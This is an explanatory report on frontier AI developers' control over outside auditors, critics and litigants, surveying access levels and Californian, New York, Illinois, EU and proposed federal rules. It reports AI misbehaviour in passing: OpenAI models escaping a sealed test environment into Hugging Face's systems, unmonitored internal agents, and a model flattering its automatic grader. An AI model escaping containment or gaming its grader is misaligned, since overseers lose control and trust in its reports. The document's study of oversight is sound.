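# Can AI developers exclude outside auditors, critics and litigants from reviews of their safety measures?

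## What is being reviewed, and who counts as an outsider?

An AI developer is a company that trains AI models. A few of these companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build models that are among the most capable in the world and are usually called frontier developers. When they check their models for danger, their own staff choose the tests, judge whether the safeguards are good enough and write the public report. The companies also mostly choose who else may check the models.

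Safety measures are the tests, safeguards, monitoring and internal rules by which a developer tries to keep its models from causing harm. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts these harms into four groups: deliberate misuse, such as attacking a computer network; unintended model behavior; theft or sabotage of the model or users' data; and harms from people's interactions with chatbots, such as emotional dependence or self-harm. The chatbot harms are the least covered. Company policies address them only in part, Brundage and colleagues find, and the California and New York statutes on frontier AI leave them out.

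### What developers check

Testing comes first, and the developer's own staff do most of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) illustrates the range. Staff attacked the model with "jailbreaks", prompts that try to get round its refusals. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, they found that Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as its predecessor. They also concluded that Astra could find unknown security flaws and develop attacks on them without human guidance, which made it the first OpenAI model at the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability. One outside firm, Gray Swan, also ran its own attacks.

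A system card is a public report on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Brundage and colleagues liken it to a company's financial statements, which management prepares and an auditor from another firm examines. To its credit, OpenAI revised the Astra card within three weeks of publishing it, because staff had misconfigured a medical test and some of the scores were wrong. But until then, an outsider who doubted those scores would have had to rerun the test to find the error.

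Developers base these tests on a written safety framework, which sets out how dangerous a model must be before particular safeguards become compulsory. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the company must not release a model at the "High" level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and a "Critical" model needs safeguards even during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI (2026) has since added a second document that aligns its practices with Californian and European law. Anthropic's equivalent, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has chapters on regular risk reports, redaction (removing passages before publication) and external review.

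Developers also use their models inside the company, often before the public can. These internal agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, may run with fewer restrictions than the public product. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that some can reach production code, launch training runs or touch the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. So developers run automatic monitors over the agents' activity and call in a person when something looks wrong. A high coverage figure can mislead. OpenAI had reported that its monitors missed less than 0.1 per cent of internal traffic, but they were not running on the cybersecurity tests from which its models broke out in the summer of 2026.

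That breakout set off the last kind of review, the investigation after an incident. In July, OpenAI models escaped a sealed test environment and got into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After an incident like this, investigators have to reconstruct from logs what the models did and why nobody stopped them. Their findings can change the earlier stages of a developer's safety work. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that by August OpenAI had tightened its test environments, paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and begun to rewrite the framework.

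### Auditors, critics and litigants

Researchers disagree on what to call outside reviewers. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) use "third-party" for audits that the company may have commissioned. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls auditors hired by the company "external" and keeps "third-party" for those it does not hire, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits. It is easier to sort outsiders by their relationship to the developer.

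An outside auditor is a person or organisation that checks a developer's safety claims against evidence without being on its staff, nearly always by arrangement with the developer. Many sources say "assessor" or "evaluator" instead. Outside auditors include the non-profit METR, the research group Apollo Research, and government testers such as the UK AI Security Institute when they test by agreement. An embedded assessor is an auditor who works inside the company for a period, with some of the access that staff have. Much of this work falls short of an audit in the accountant's sense, which is a systematic examination of a whole organisation against a standard. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues wrote that frontier auditing of that sort did not yet exist, though they counted METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first examples at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

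Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody with significant other business at a developer should fill such a role. Accenture is not part of Anthropic, but given these ties it is fair to ask whether it is independent enough to count as an outsider.

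A critic examines a developer without being hired by it. For Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and a questionnaire. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. The reviewers also urged OpenAI to end its leadership's power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group. Four companies did not return the questionnaire, and the institute could not make them. Critics can still find problems that official testers miss. Raji and colleagues recall that the US standards agency NIST regularly tested facial-recognition products but for years failed to measure how they performed on different ethnic groups, until an outside project, Gender Shades, pushed it to do so. Asian and African American people turned out to be up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

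Litigants in this field are mostly injured people, bereaved families, advocacy groups and governments that sue a developer. The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of wrongful-death claims against OpenAI, Google and others, which allege that the companies' chatbots encouraged self-harm in users who later died by suicide. Company policies and state statutes cover this group of harms least. A critic can also be a litigant. For example, Mother Jones published the critical article *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and the magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

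Auditors, critics and litigants want different things from a review, as a hypothetical case shows. A developer is about to release a model. Its staff have sent the model 200 requests for help with breaking into computer networks, the model has refused 194, and the draft system card describes it as highly resistant to misuse. An auditor given access before release will want details of the six failures, the full list of requests, a copy of the model with its safeguards off, and the results of any earlier round of tests that the card omits. A critic starts on release day with the card and the public product. She wants to know whether the 200 requests were hard ones, and to try a few hundred of her own without losing her account. The litigant is a hospital that sues a year later, after an attacker locked its records with the model's help. Its lawyers care less about the refusal rate than about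 who knew of the six failures, what they wrote to each other at the time, and who approved the release.

### What "access" can mean

When a developer says it has given outsiders "access", this can mean anything from a customer account to a desk in its office.

| What the outsider gets | What it makes possible | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Testing the model as customers meet it | Anything before release; what the model can do without its safeguards |
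| The unreleased model | Finding dangerous abilities before the public has them, by sending inputs and reading outputs (black-box access) | The causes of the behaviour, and some hidden abilities |
| Model internals | Inspecting the activity inside the model and retraining it to draw out hidden abilities (white-box access) | How the company uses and guards the model |
| Test results and logs | Rechecking the developer's figures and looking for missing runs | What managers decided on the strength of the figures |
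| Internal documents | Reading incident reports, decision records and board minutes | Whatever nobody wrote down |
| Free conversation with staff | Hearing how things work in practice, and where employees have doubts | What staff do not know or will not say |

The order is rough. Brundage and colleagues put documents, source code and training data under a separate heading, "outside-the-box" access, because an auditor can have company records without seeing the model's internal workings. Grey-box access is a middle level that shows the outsider some of those workings, such as the probabilities behind each word the model produces. Brundage and colleagues report that, as of January 2026, most evaluators had the same access as any customer, and the few who tested a model early rarely got it more than a few weeks before launch.

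The time outside testers get matters as much as the depth of their access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats model access, information about the model and time separately, and a developer can give outsiders plenty of one and little of the others. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time, testers have little chance to rerun a failed test or follow up an odd result, however deep their access.

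Developers do have reasons to limit access. A skilled evaluator can use those word probabilities to work out a model's size and architecture, and one who serves several companies may unintentionally carry know-how between them. Conversations with staff are even harder to control, because an employee may volunteer a worry that he has never raised with his managers. Auditors value these conversations largely for that reason. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports a complaint by the researcher Sydney Von Arx that none of the embedded assessors OpenAI brought in that November could read the company's internal Slack messages.

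An outsider with extensive access may still have little freedom to publish. The results may stay secret, or the public may learn only that a review took place, or receive a summary or a detailed report. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend that the evaluator keep editorial control and that the developer have only a narrow right to redact sensitive material. Contracts vary and are mostly confidential. Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, allow redaction of confidential information but not of a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Assessors may publish what they learn in talks with staff only if they can establish it independently or OpenAI supplies an attestation, a formal statement confirming it.

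A critic sees only what any customer sees, but the developer doesn't edit her report. Litigants may see the most sensitive documents, but a protective order, a court's limit on the use of evidence, can forbid them to show those documents to anyone else.

### Four doors and their keys

A private company has no general duty to show its models, test logs or records to whoever asks, so anyone who wants more than the public product needs a contract, a statute or a court order. Companies in other industries start with the same control, but legislators have limited it. Raji and colleagues surveyed audit systems in finance, health, environmental protection and other fields, and found that every one had some mechanism for accessing confidential information. AI had no comparable mechanism in 2022. Some federal inspectors don't need a company's invitation. The US nuclear regulator stations at least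 two resident inspectors at each power plant, and no American slaughterhouse may process animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present.

Outside reviewers of AI safety measures still usually need the developer's invitation, and the frameworks let the developer decide when to give one. Anthropic promises outside evaluation "as appropriate" and OpenAI "when available and feasible". The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, recommends it "where appropriate" in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). Anthropic has committed itself to slightly more. Under version 3.0 of its policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an independent reviewer must examine a risk report if the model is "highly capable" and the company deems the report significantly redacted, so the company still judges whether the condition is met. Since April 2026, Anthropic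 has also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body within its governance, request an external review and approve the choice of reviewers (Anthropic 2026).

Public promises are weaker than contracts. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged "employee-like access" for independent evaluators. The programme that followed in November was narrower, and a pledge like Altman's gives no particular evaluator a right to demand the promised access.

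Legislators can give outsiders a legal right of access, as they have for nuclear inspectors, but they do not always do so. Illinois instead requires each large frontier developer to hire its own independent auditor every year. In a government inquiry or a review of models by officials, the agency decides whom to hear and what to disclose. The US Federal Trade Commission, for example, has opened an industry-wide inquiry into AI companies, where it can learn things that critics will never read. Much government testing happens only at the developer's invitation. The US testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, works through voluntary agreements with developers. For this reason, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) argues that the center's evaluations may be rigorous without being independent of the industry.

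A private person can force a developer to hand over internal documents only by suing, during the stage of the case that American lawyers call discovery. A judge controls this process and will order disclosure only for someone with a legal claim, which most auditors and critics lack.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues warn that once a developer has shared board minutes and unredacted incident reports with an assessor, those documents may become open to compelled disclosure. A company that fears being sued therefore has a reason to show assessors less. They suggest that the assessment contract require the assessor to notify the developer of any legal demand for these documents, where the law allows, and to seek a protective order for the sensitive ones.

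## Does any law give outside auditors a right of access?

Illinois comes closest to giving outside auditors a right of access. From 2028, large frontier developers there must hire an independent auditor every year and let the auditor see whatever the audit reasonably requires. But the developer chooses the auditor, and only the state's Attorney General can sue a developer that withholds something. No other American statute requires a frontier developer to show its safety records to an outside auditor. In the European Union, officials can demand documents and can test a model themselves or through experts they appoint.

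Three different arrangements are often called "mandatory access". A duty to be audited requires the developer to hire an auditor or pay a fine, but gives no access to auditors it doesn't hire. A regulator's right to inspect lets officials demand test logs even from a company that has never let anyone else in. An auditor's own right of access lets her demand information from the company herself. British company auditors have this right, even though the company chooses and pays them. Under section 499 of the Companies Act 2006, an auditor may see any of the company's books at any time and may require its staff to explain them. Under section 501, an employee who fails to answer without delay commits an offence.

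### California and New York: publish, and describe your outsiders

Most legislators have started with documentation requirements. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of an emerging consensus that frontier developers should implement and publish safety frameworks, and California was the first state to require this by law.

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from January 2026. According to the California Legislature's summary, the Attorney General could have obtained the auditor's unredacted report on request. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Its successor, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, does not require audits, and analysts for the California State Assembly described its approach as "very light-touch". Under SB 53, large developers must publish a safety framework, issue a transparency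 report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also counts extended whistleblower protections among the main duties. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation.

New York has a similar law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the March 2026 amendments as a substantial overhaul that closely tracks California's law. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer's framework must describe in detail how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and test its safeguards, and its transparency report must state how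 far outside evaluators were involved. A developer could apparently comply by reporting that no outside evaluators were involved. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that the law leaves outside involvement almost entirely to the developer's discretion.

The two clauses still have some force, because a large developer must also comply with whatever framework it publishes. If a company writes that METR will test every new model before release and then releases one without that testing, New York's Attorney General could seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These penalties give companies a reason to promise less. The hedged promises that Anthropic and OpenAI already make would be very hard to breach.

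A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will receive incident reports and regular summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally. RAISE gives the office no express power to test a model, read the logs or send anyone to inspect a developer. The office can write rules and may consider additional reporting requirements, so it could probably ask for more written reports.

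Some New York legislators want to go further. Smith Moses' *Require AI Safety Audits* (2026), a page that tracks the proposal, shows that Senator Gounardes introduced a bill on 15 May to add a "third party verifier" to RAISE. By July its Assembly counterpart was still in committee. The Senate bill would give the verifier unredacted versions of all the documents a developer publishes and everything it submits to the state. The verifier would also have to report whether the developer's statements to the public or to officials are inconsistent with the verifier's findings. In the hypothetical case from the previous section, this reporting duty would require the verifier to present the developer's claim of high resistance to misuse alongside the six failures and the omitted tests.

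### Illinois: an auditor every year

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois was the third state to regulate large AI developers and went significantly further than the other two. The audit is new, but the law otherwise largely follows those of California and New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

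The duty to hire an auditor applies to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A laboratory that spent billions on training but had almost no revenue would be exempt. Covered developers must hire an auditor from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if that is later.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses its auditor, within limits. The auditor needs demonstrated competence and experience of working with people who understand frontier safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the results. The Act does not define "financial interest". Shares would obviously count, but it is much less clear whether a joint business group like Accenture's with Anthropic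 would. This question will probably be disputed before 2028.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's transparency rules, including its duty to follow its own framework. This is narrower than checking whether the models are safe. If the framework promises 200 hacking requests before each release and a review of every failure, the auditor will want proof that staff sent the requests and reviewed the six failures. Judging the quality of the requests is mostly outside her job. But the same part of the Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the audit has to cover those statements too. If the omitted tests bore on a catastrophic risk, such as a huge cyberattack, she could reasonably insist on seeing them.

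The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including the unredacted originals of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The provision doesn't mention interviews with staff, systems or the model itself. An auditor might argue that a copy of the model is material she needs, and the developer might reply that her job is only to check documents. The developer may also require her to read the materials on its premises, forbid her to take notes or copies, and bind her to confidentiality, if it does so to protect trade secrets, security or public safety.

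Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must post a summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the Attorney General. The developer makes the redactions itself, and must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as its reasons for secrecy allow. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version, whereas the vetoed Californian bill would have given that right to that state's Attorney General. If a developer blacked out an embarrassing passage and called it a trade secret, the officials who enforce the Act would see only the redacted copy, though they might obtain the full text through a lawsuit. The Act exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters evidently thought the state might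 obtain some.

A developer that hires no auditor faces the same maximum penalties as in New York, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The smaller sum is at most 0.2 per cent of a covered company's revenue, and far less for the largest companies. Refusing to show an auditor a particular file is harder to punish, because the Act sets no separate penalty for it. The Attorney General would have to argue that an audit without the file was not the audit the Act requires. The auditor cannot take that argument to court herself, but her report must list the kind of information she reviewed, so a careful reader may notice what is missing.

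According to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, later amendments to the bill addressed concerns from Anthropic, the advocacy group Secure AI, Senate Republicans and the state's own emergency agency. They clarified the auditor's qualifications and the rules for protecting proprietary information. Legislators also moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028 and added a clause barring private lawsuits.

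### Three proposals in Congress

No federal statute requires outside review of frontier models. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has set 31 December as the date by which frontier developers should hire external safety auditors, but Congress has passed no law to support this.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) shows what a much stronger audit law might look like. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republicans and three Democrats as sponsors of the version that reached the House on 23 July. That text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), imposes greater duties on larger companies.

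A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must hire an auditor annually. Much of this part matches the Illinois Act, including the ban on financial interests and the limits on note-taking. But it gives auditors wider access, covering "materials, records, personnel, systems" and all other information reasonably necessary, so an auditor could ask an engineer what happened. The spending test also covers well-funded laboratories with few customers, which the Illinois Act would miss.

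Developers above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending also need a second outsider, an "independent verification organisation" with a government licence. To get the licence, the organisation must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its testing methods for approval by a new Under Secretary of Commerce. It judges whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, based on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. This is a much broader judgement than whether a company followed its own rules, and much harder to certify.

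The verifier would work on a fixed cycle:

1. It asks for unredacted records, systems and conversations with staff, and the developer must provide them promptly. Any security conditions have to be narrowly tailored to protecting trade secrets and confidential business information.
2. At least every six months it sends a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same moment, so the developer has no chance to soften the text before the government reads it. The report must describe any material limit on what the verifier could see.
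3. The developer has 14 days to set out its corrective actions, and the verifier has seven more to give a signed opinion on whether they are enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. The Under Secretary and the US Attorney General can have the full version on request, and a federal or participating state attorney general who thinks a redaction too broad can ask the Under Secretary to review it.

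A developer that kept the verifier out would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each day it did so. Thirty days of refusal could cost $30 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. The verifier could also refer the refusal to prosecutors. If the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model.

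This is about as close as any American proposal comes to giving auditors a right of access. But the developer would still choose its verifier from the licensed ones, and nothing in the July text stops a company from replacing a strict verifier with a lenient one. The Commerce Department could prevent this in its licensing rules. The sponsors seem to have seen the general danger of lenient verification, since a verifier can lose its licence if models it approved turn out not to be acceptably safe.

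Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and that Jay Obernolte, who co-led the original, is not formally on the new version. The revised bill still relies on independent verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards. It also leaves stronger state laws in place, which is a big change for auditors in Illinois. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, according to Trahan's office, the earlier bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. A developer may satisfy the Illinois Act by following a federal law that the state has designated as equivalent, but only if that law requires independent audits at least as strict in substance.

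Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses independent verification organisations, but within a licensing system that would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A company that refused to co-operate presumably could not get a licence, which for most companies would be far worse than a fine.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would have government evaluators, rather than private firms, inspect AI companies. The evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before anyone inside or outside the company used them, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, but they think its biggest problem is timing, since most of its measures would start only after 18 months. Government evaluators wouldn't depend on developers for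 fees, which removes the conflict of interest that worries critics of hired auditors. But the draft wouldn't give independent auditors outside government access as embedded evaluators.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes Democrats as eager to use the majorities they won in both chambers in November, though what they will do on AI is still unclear.

### The European Union: the inspector decides

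The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not generally require developers to hire outside auditors. Companies must evaluate general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk" and test them with simulated attacks. The Act presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A recital, an explanatory paragraph at the front of the Act, mentions both internal and independent external testing, "as appropriate".

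The EU goes further on inspection than any American state. Under Article 91, the European Commission can demand a developer's technical documentation and any additional information it needs to check compliance. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model itself if that information isn't enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it. The Commission may request access through an API (a programmatic connection to the model) or by other technical means, including the source code. It may appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations on its behalf.

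Those experts have the strongest legal position of any outsiders under these laws, because the developer has no say in choosing them. But they have no right of access of their own. An expert the Commission hasn't appointed has no more access than any customer, and an appointed one can see only what the Commission requests. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum is €300 million. Under the Act's original timetable, these powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties.

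The duty to bring in outsiders is in a separate document, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. The Code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to have qualified independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to testing it internally. The chapter gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations, several times as long as outside testers had with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

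There are two exceptions. A developer may skip the outsiders if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the process. It may also skip them if it looked early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The first exception makes sense for a minor update, but its value depends on how honestly the developer makes the comparison. Under the second, the developer decides who is qualified, so it could set the bar so high that nobody meets it. The Commission could question that, but only after the fact.

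### Employees, critics and injured people

Some of these laws give employees stronger rights than they give outside auditors. The Illinois Act bars developers from preventing or punishing staff reports of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or of a breach of the Act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and pass the reports to directors every quarter, except any director accused in them. California has similar protections and lets employees sue over retaliation. RAISE has no whistleblower section. Article 87 of the EU AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to breaches of that Act.

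In Illinois, the protection covers only employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they speak to the state, to federal authorities or to people with authority inside the company. The list doesn't include outside auditors or journalists, though a short amendment could add auditors. An engineer who tells an auditor which tests to ask about would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act, if it covers her at all.

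Critics can read published documents, some of them redacted, and in Illinois and New York members of the public can fill in a form to report critical safety incidents. Officials must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. In both states a loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so OpenAI's July breakout would probably not have qualified on that ground. The July text of the FRONTIER Act drops the injury condition. The EU's AI Act gives some outsiders a formal right to complain to the AI Office about a general-purpose model, but they are "downstream providers", companies that build products on it. The Digital Services Act, also an EU law, gives researchers a separate way to seek data from large online platforms.

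American state laws offer injured people almost nothing directly. The New York and Illinois laws expressly create no private right to sue over violations, but they leave existing remedies alone, so a family can still bring an ordinary negligence claim. These statutes address catastrophic risks, which start at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, so a single death would fall far below the threshold. At the federal level, the SAFE AI Act draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, while the July FRONTIER Act would shield licensed verifiers from suits over catastrophic harm unless the victim could show, by clear and convincing evidence, that the verifier's wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. The FRONTIER Act would also bar discovery until the court had ruled on any motion to dismiss.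 Few firms would want to certify a frontier model without some kind of shield, but under this one a hospital whose systems went down could not sue a verifier that had approved the model, however careless the verifier had been.

The table compares the enacted laws, the European Code and the July text of the FRONTIER Act.

| Law | Who must have an outside review | Who picks the reviewer | What the reviewer may see | What the public gets | If the developer refuses |
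|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Nobody | The developer, if it wants one | Whatever the developer agrees to show | Framework and transparency reports | No penalty, unless refusal breaches its own framework |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Nobody | The developer, if it wants one | Whatever the developer agrees to show | Framework and transparency reports | No penalty, unless refusal breaches its own framework |
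| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, yearly | The developer | "Materials" reasonably necessary for the audit | Summary and redacted report | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, for failing to have the required audit |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit (bill) | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years | The developer | Materials, records, staff and systems | Summary and redacted report | Up to $1 million a day |
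| FRONTIER Act, verifier (bill) | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years | The developer, from licensed organisations | The same, unredacted and on request | Summary and redacted report, with a review of disputed redactions | Up to $1 million a day |
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Any general-purpose model developer the Commission decides to evaluate | The Commission | Documents, the model and source code, as the Commission requests | Nothing automatically | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
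| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Signatories, for systemic risks, with two exceptions | The developer | Enough access and time for a proper evaluation | Summaries, where needed to manage the risk | No fine under the Code itself; the Commission can enforce the Act |

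## On what terms do developers let chosen assessors in?

Developers largely set the terms themselves. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised that embedded assessors would have about the same access as employees. OpenAI has since signed agreements with four organisations, but the published terms give none of them that much access. Anthropic has hired a consultancy and promised it employee-level access, but when it announced the deal it had not yet worked out what the consultants could see or how they would report it.

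### The September pledges

In an essay on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly, and he committed Anthropic to embedding independent evaluators. Altman then promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI the same day. Reuters reported in The Indian Express that Amodei wanted evaluators to have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", and that OpenAI agreed days later that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

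Employee-like access would be extensive. An OpenAI researcher investigating why a model began to behave oddly in training can search the code, read what colleagues wrote to each other that week and question the engineers, without first telling anyone what she hopes to find. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes similar access for embedded evaluators, who would observe models during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys them, and speak directly to employees. They could then check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments.

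Evaluators wanted the terms settled before developers let anyone in. On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR and Miles Brundage's auditing institute, published an open letter. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell signed it, and more than 200 researchers had signed by October. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that the letter calls for evaluators to have the same access to systems, data, tools and spaces as the company's own assessors. They should also be able to reach the board and other governing bodies, publish their results freely and be protected from retaliation. The letter also calls for each company to bring in several evaluators with different specialities.

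The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes the letter's minimum conditions for independence. Under these conditions, an evaluator cannot be owned or governed by a frontier developer, do other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on its findings.

Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture on the day the letter came out. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes attacking the models to expose flaws ("red-teaming"), testing safeguards and assessing whether models do what their developers intend ("alignment"). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture describes its evaluators as working "alongside Anthropic's internal teams", and its chief executive looks forward to partnering with Anthropic. Accountants don't usually talk this way about a company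 they audit.

Anthropic has at least acknowledged the problem of paying its own evaluator. It says long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that, in the meantime, Anthropic has talked to METR and others about trying parts of embedded evaluation that those groups would fund themselves. The Accenture deal isn't exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes a promise to name more evaluators.

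OpenAI set out its conditions on 22 September, in a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside safety experts. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test*, explains that the first of four areas for review is the company's "safety cases". A safety case is a structured argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity, such as training a model or using it internally. Assessors would ask whether the evidence holds up and whether staff followed the conditions in the safety case. Checking whether staff followed the conditions comes close to a real audit of conduct. The document also gives developers time to fix problems before assessors publish, and the right to request redactions.

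### October: who approves the report?

Despite the promises about publication, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October, two people familiar with the contract talks told Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Negotiators discussed having employees watch the teams work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

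Both companies disputed this account. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions and decide what to publish. With new firms, Anthropic reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the firm learned how Anthropic's models operate and the two sides built a working relationship. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it redacts confidential information as standard practice, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

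A company whose approval is required can hold up a whole report or send it back until the wording suits, whereas redactions leave gaps that a careful reader can see. Anthropic's answer therefore gives the least freedom to the newest evaluators, who have the most reason to please it. Faculty may be one of them. Accenture says that Faculty has tested models for some of the world's leading AI labs, but doesn't name Anthropic.

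By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently moved on, according to one of Reuters's sources. OpenAI's position had also shifted since the summer. In October it said evaluators could disclose that something was missing, which it had not let them do independently in a pilot weeks earlier. In that pilot, from 21 July to 11 August, METR and the non-profit Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's internal monitoring. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports the terms. OpenAI's staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions.

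Even with that right, a developer may be able to block publication of a lot of information by calling it "confidential". Reuters saw a contract that can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Technology companies put such clauses in most of their contracts. An evaluator has reason to object to them, unlike a firm that maintains OpenAI's payroll software, because the facts a developer guards most closely are often relevant to risk. For example, if a model learns to flatter the automatic grader that scores its answers and neglects what users asked for, the grader's design would explain the misbehaviour, but it is probably a trade secret.

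Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood said the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents influenced how they drafted and redacted their report on the Hugging Face breach.

### Five agreements side by side

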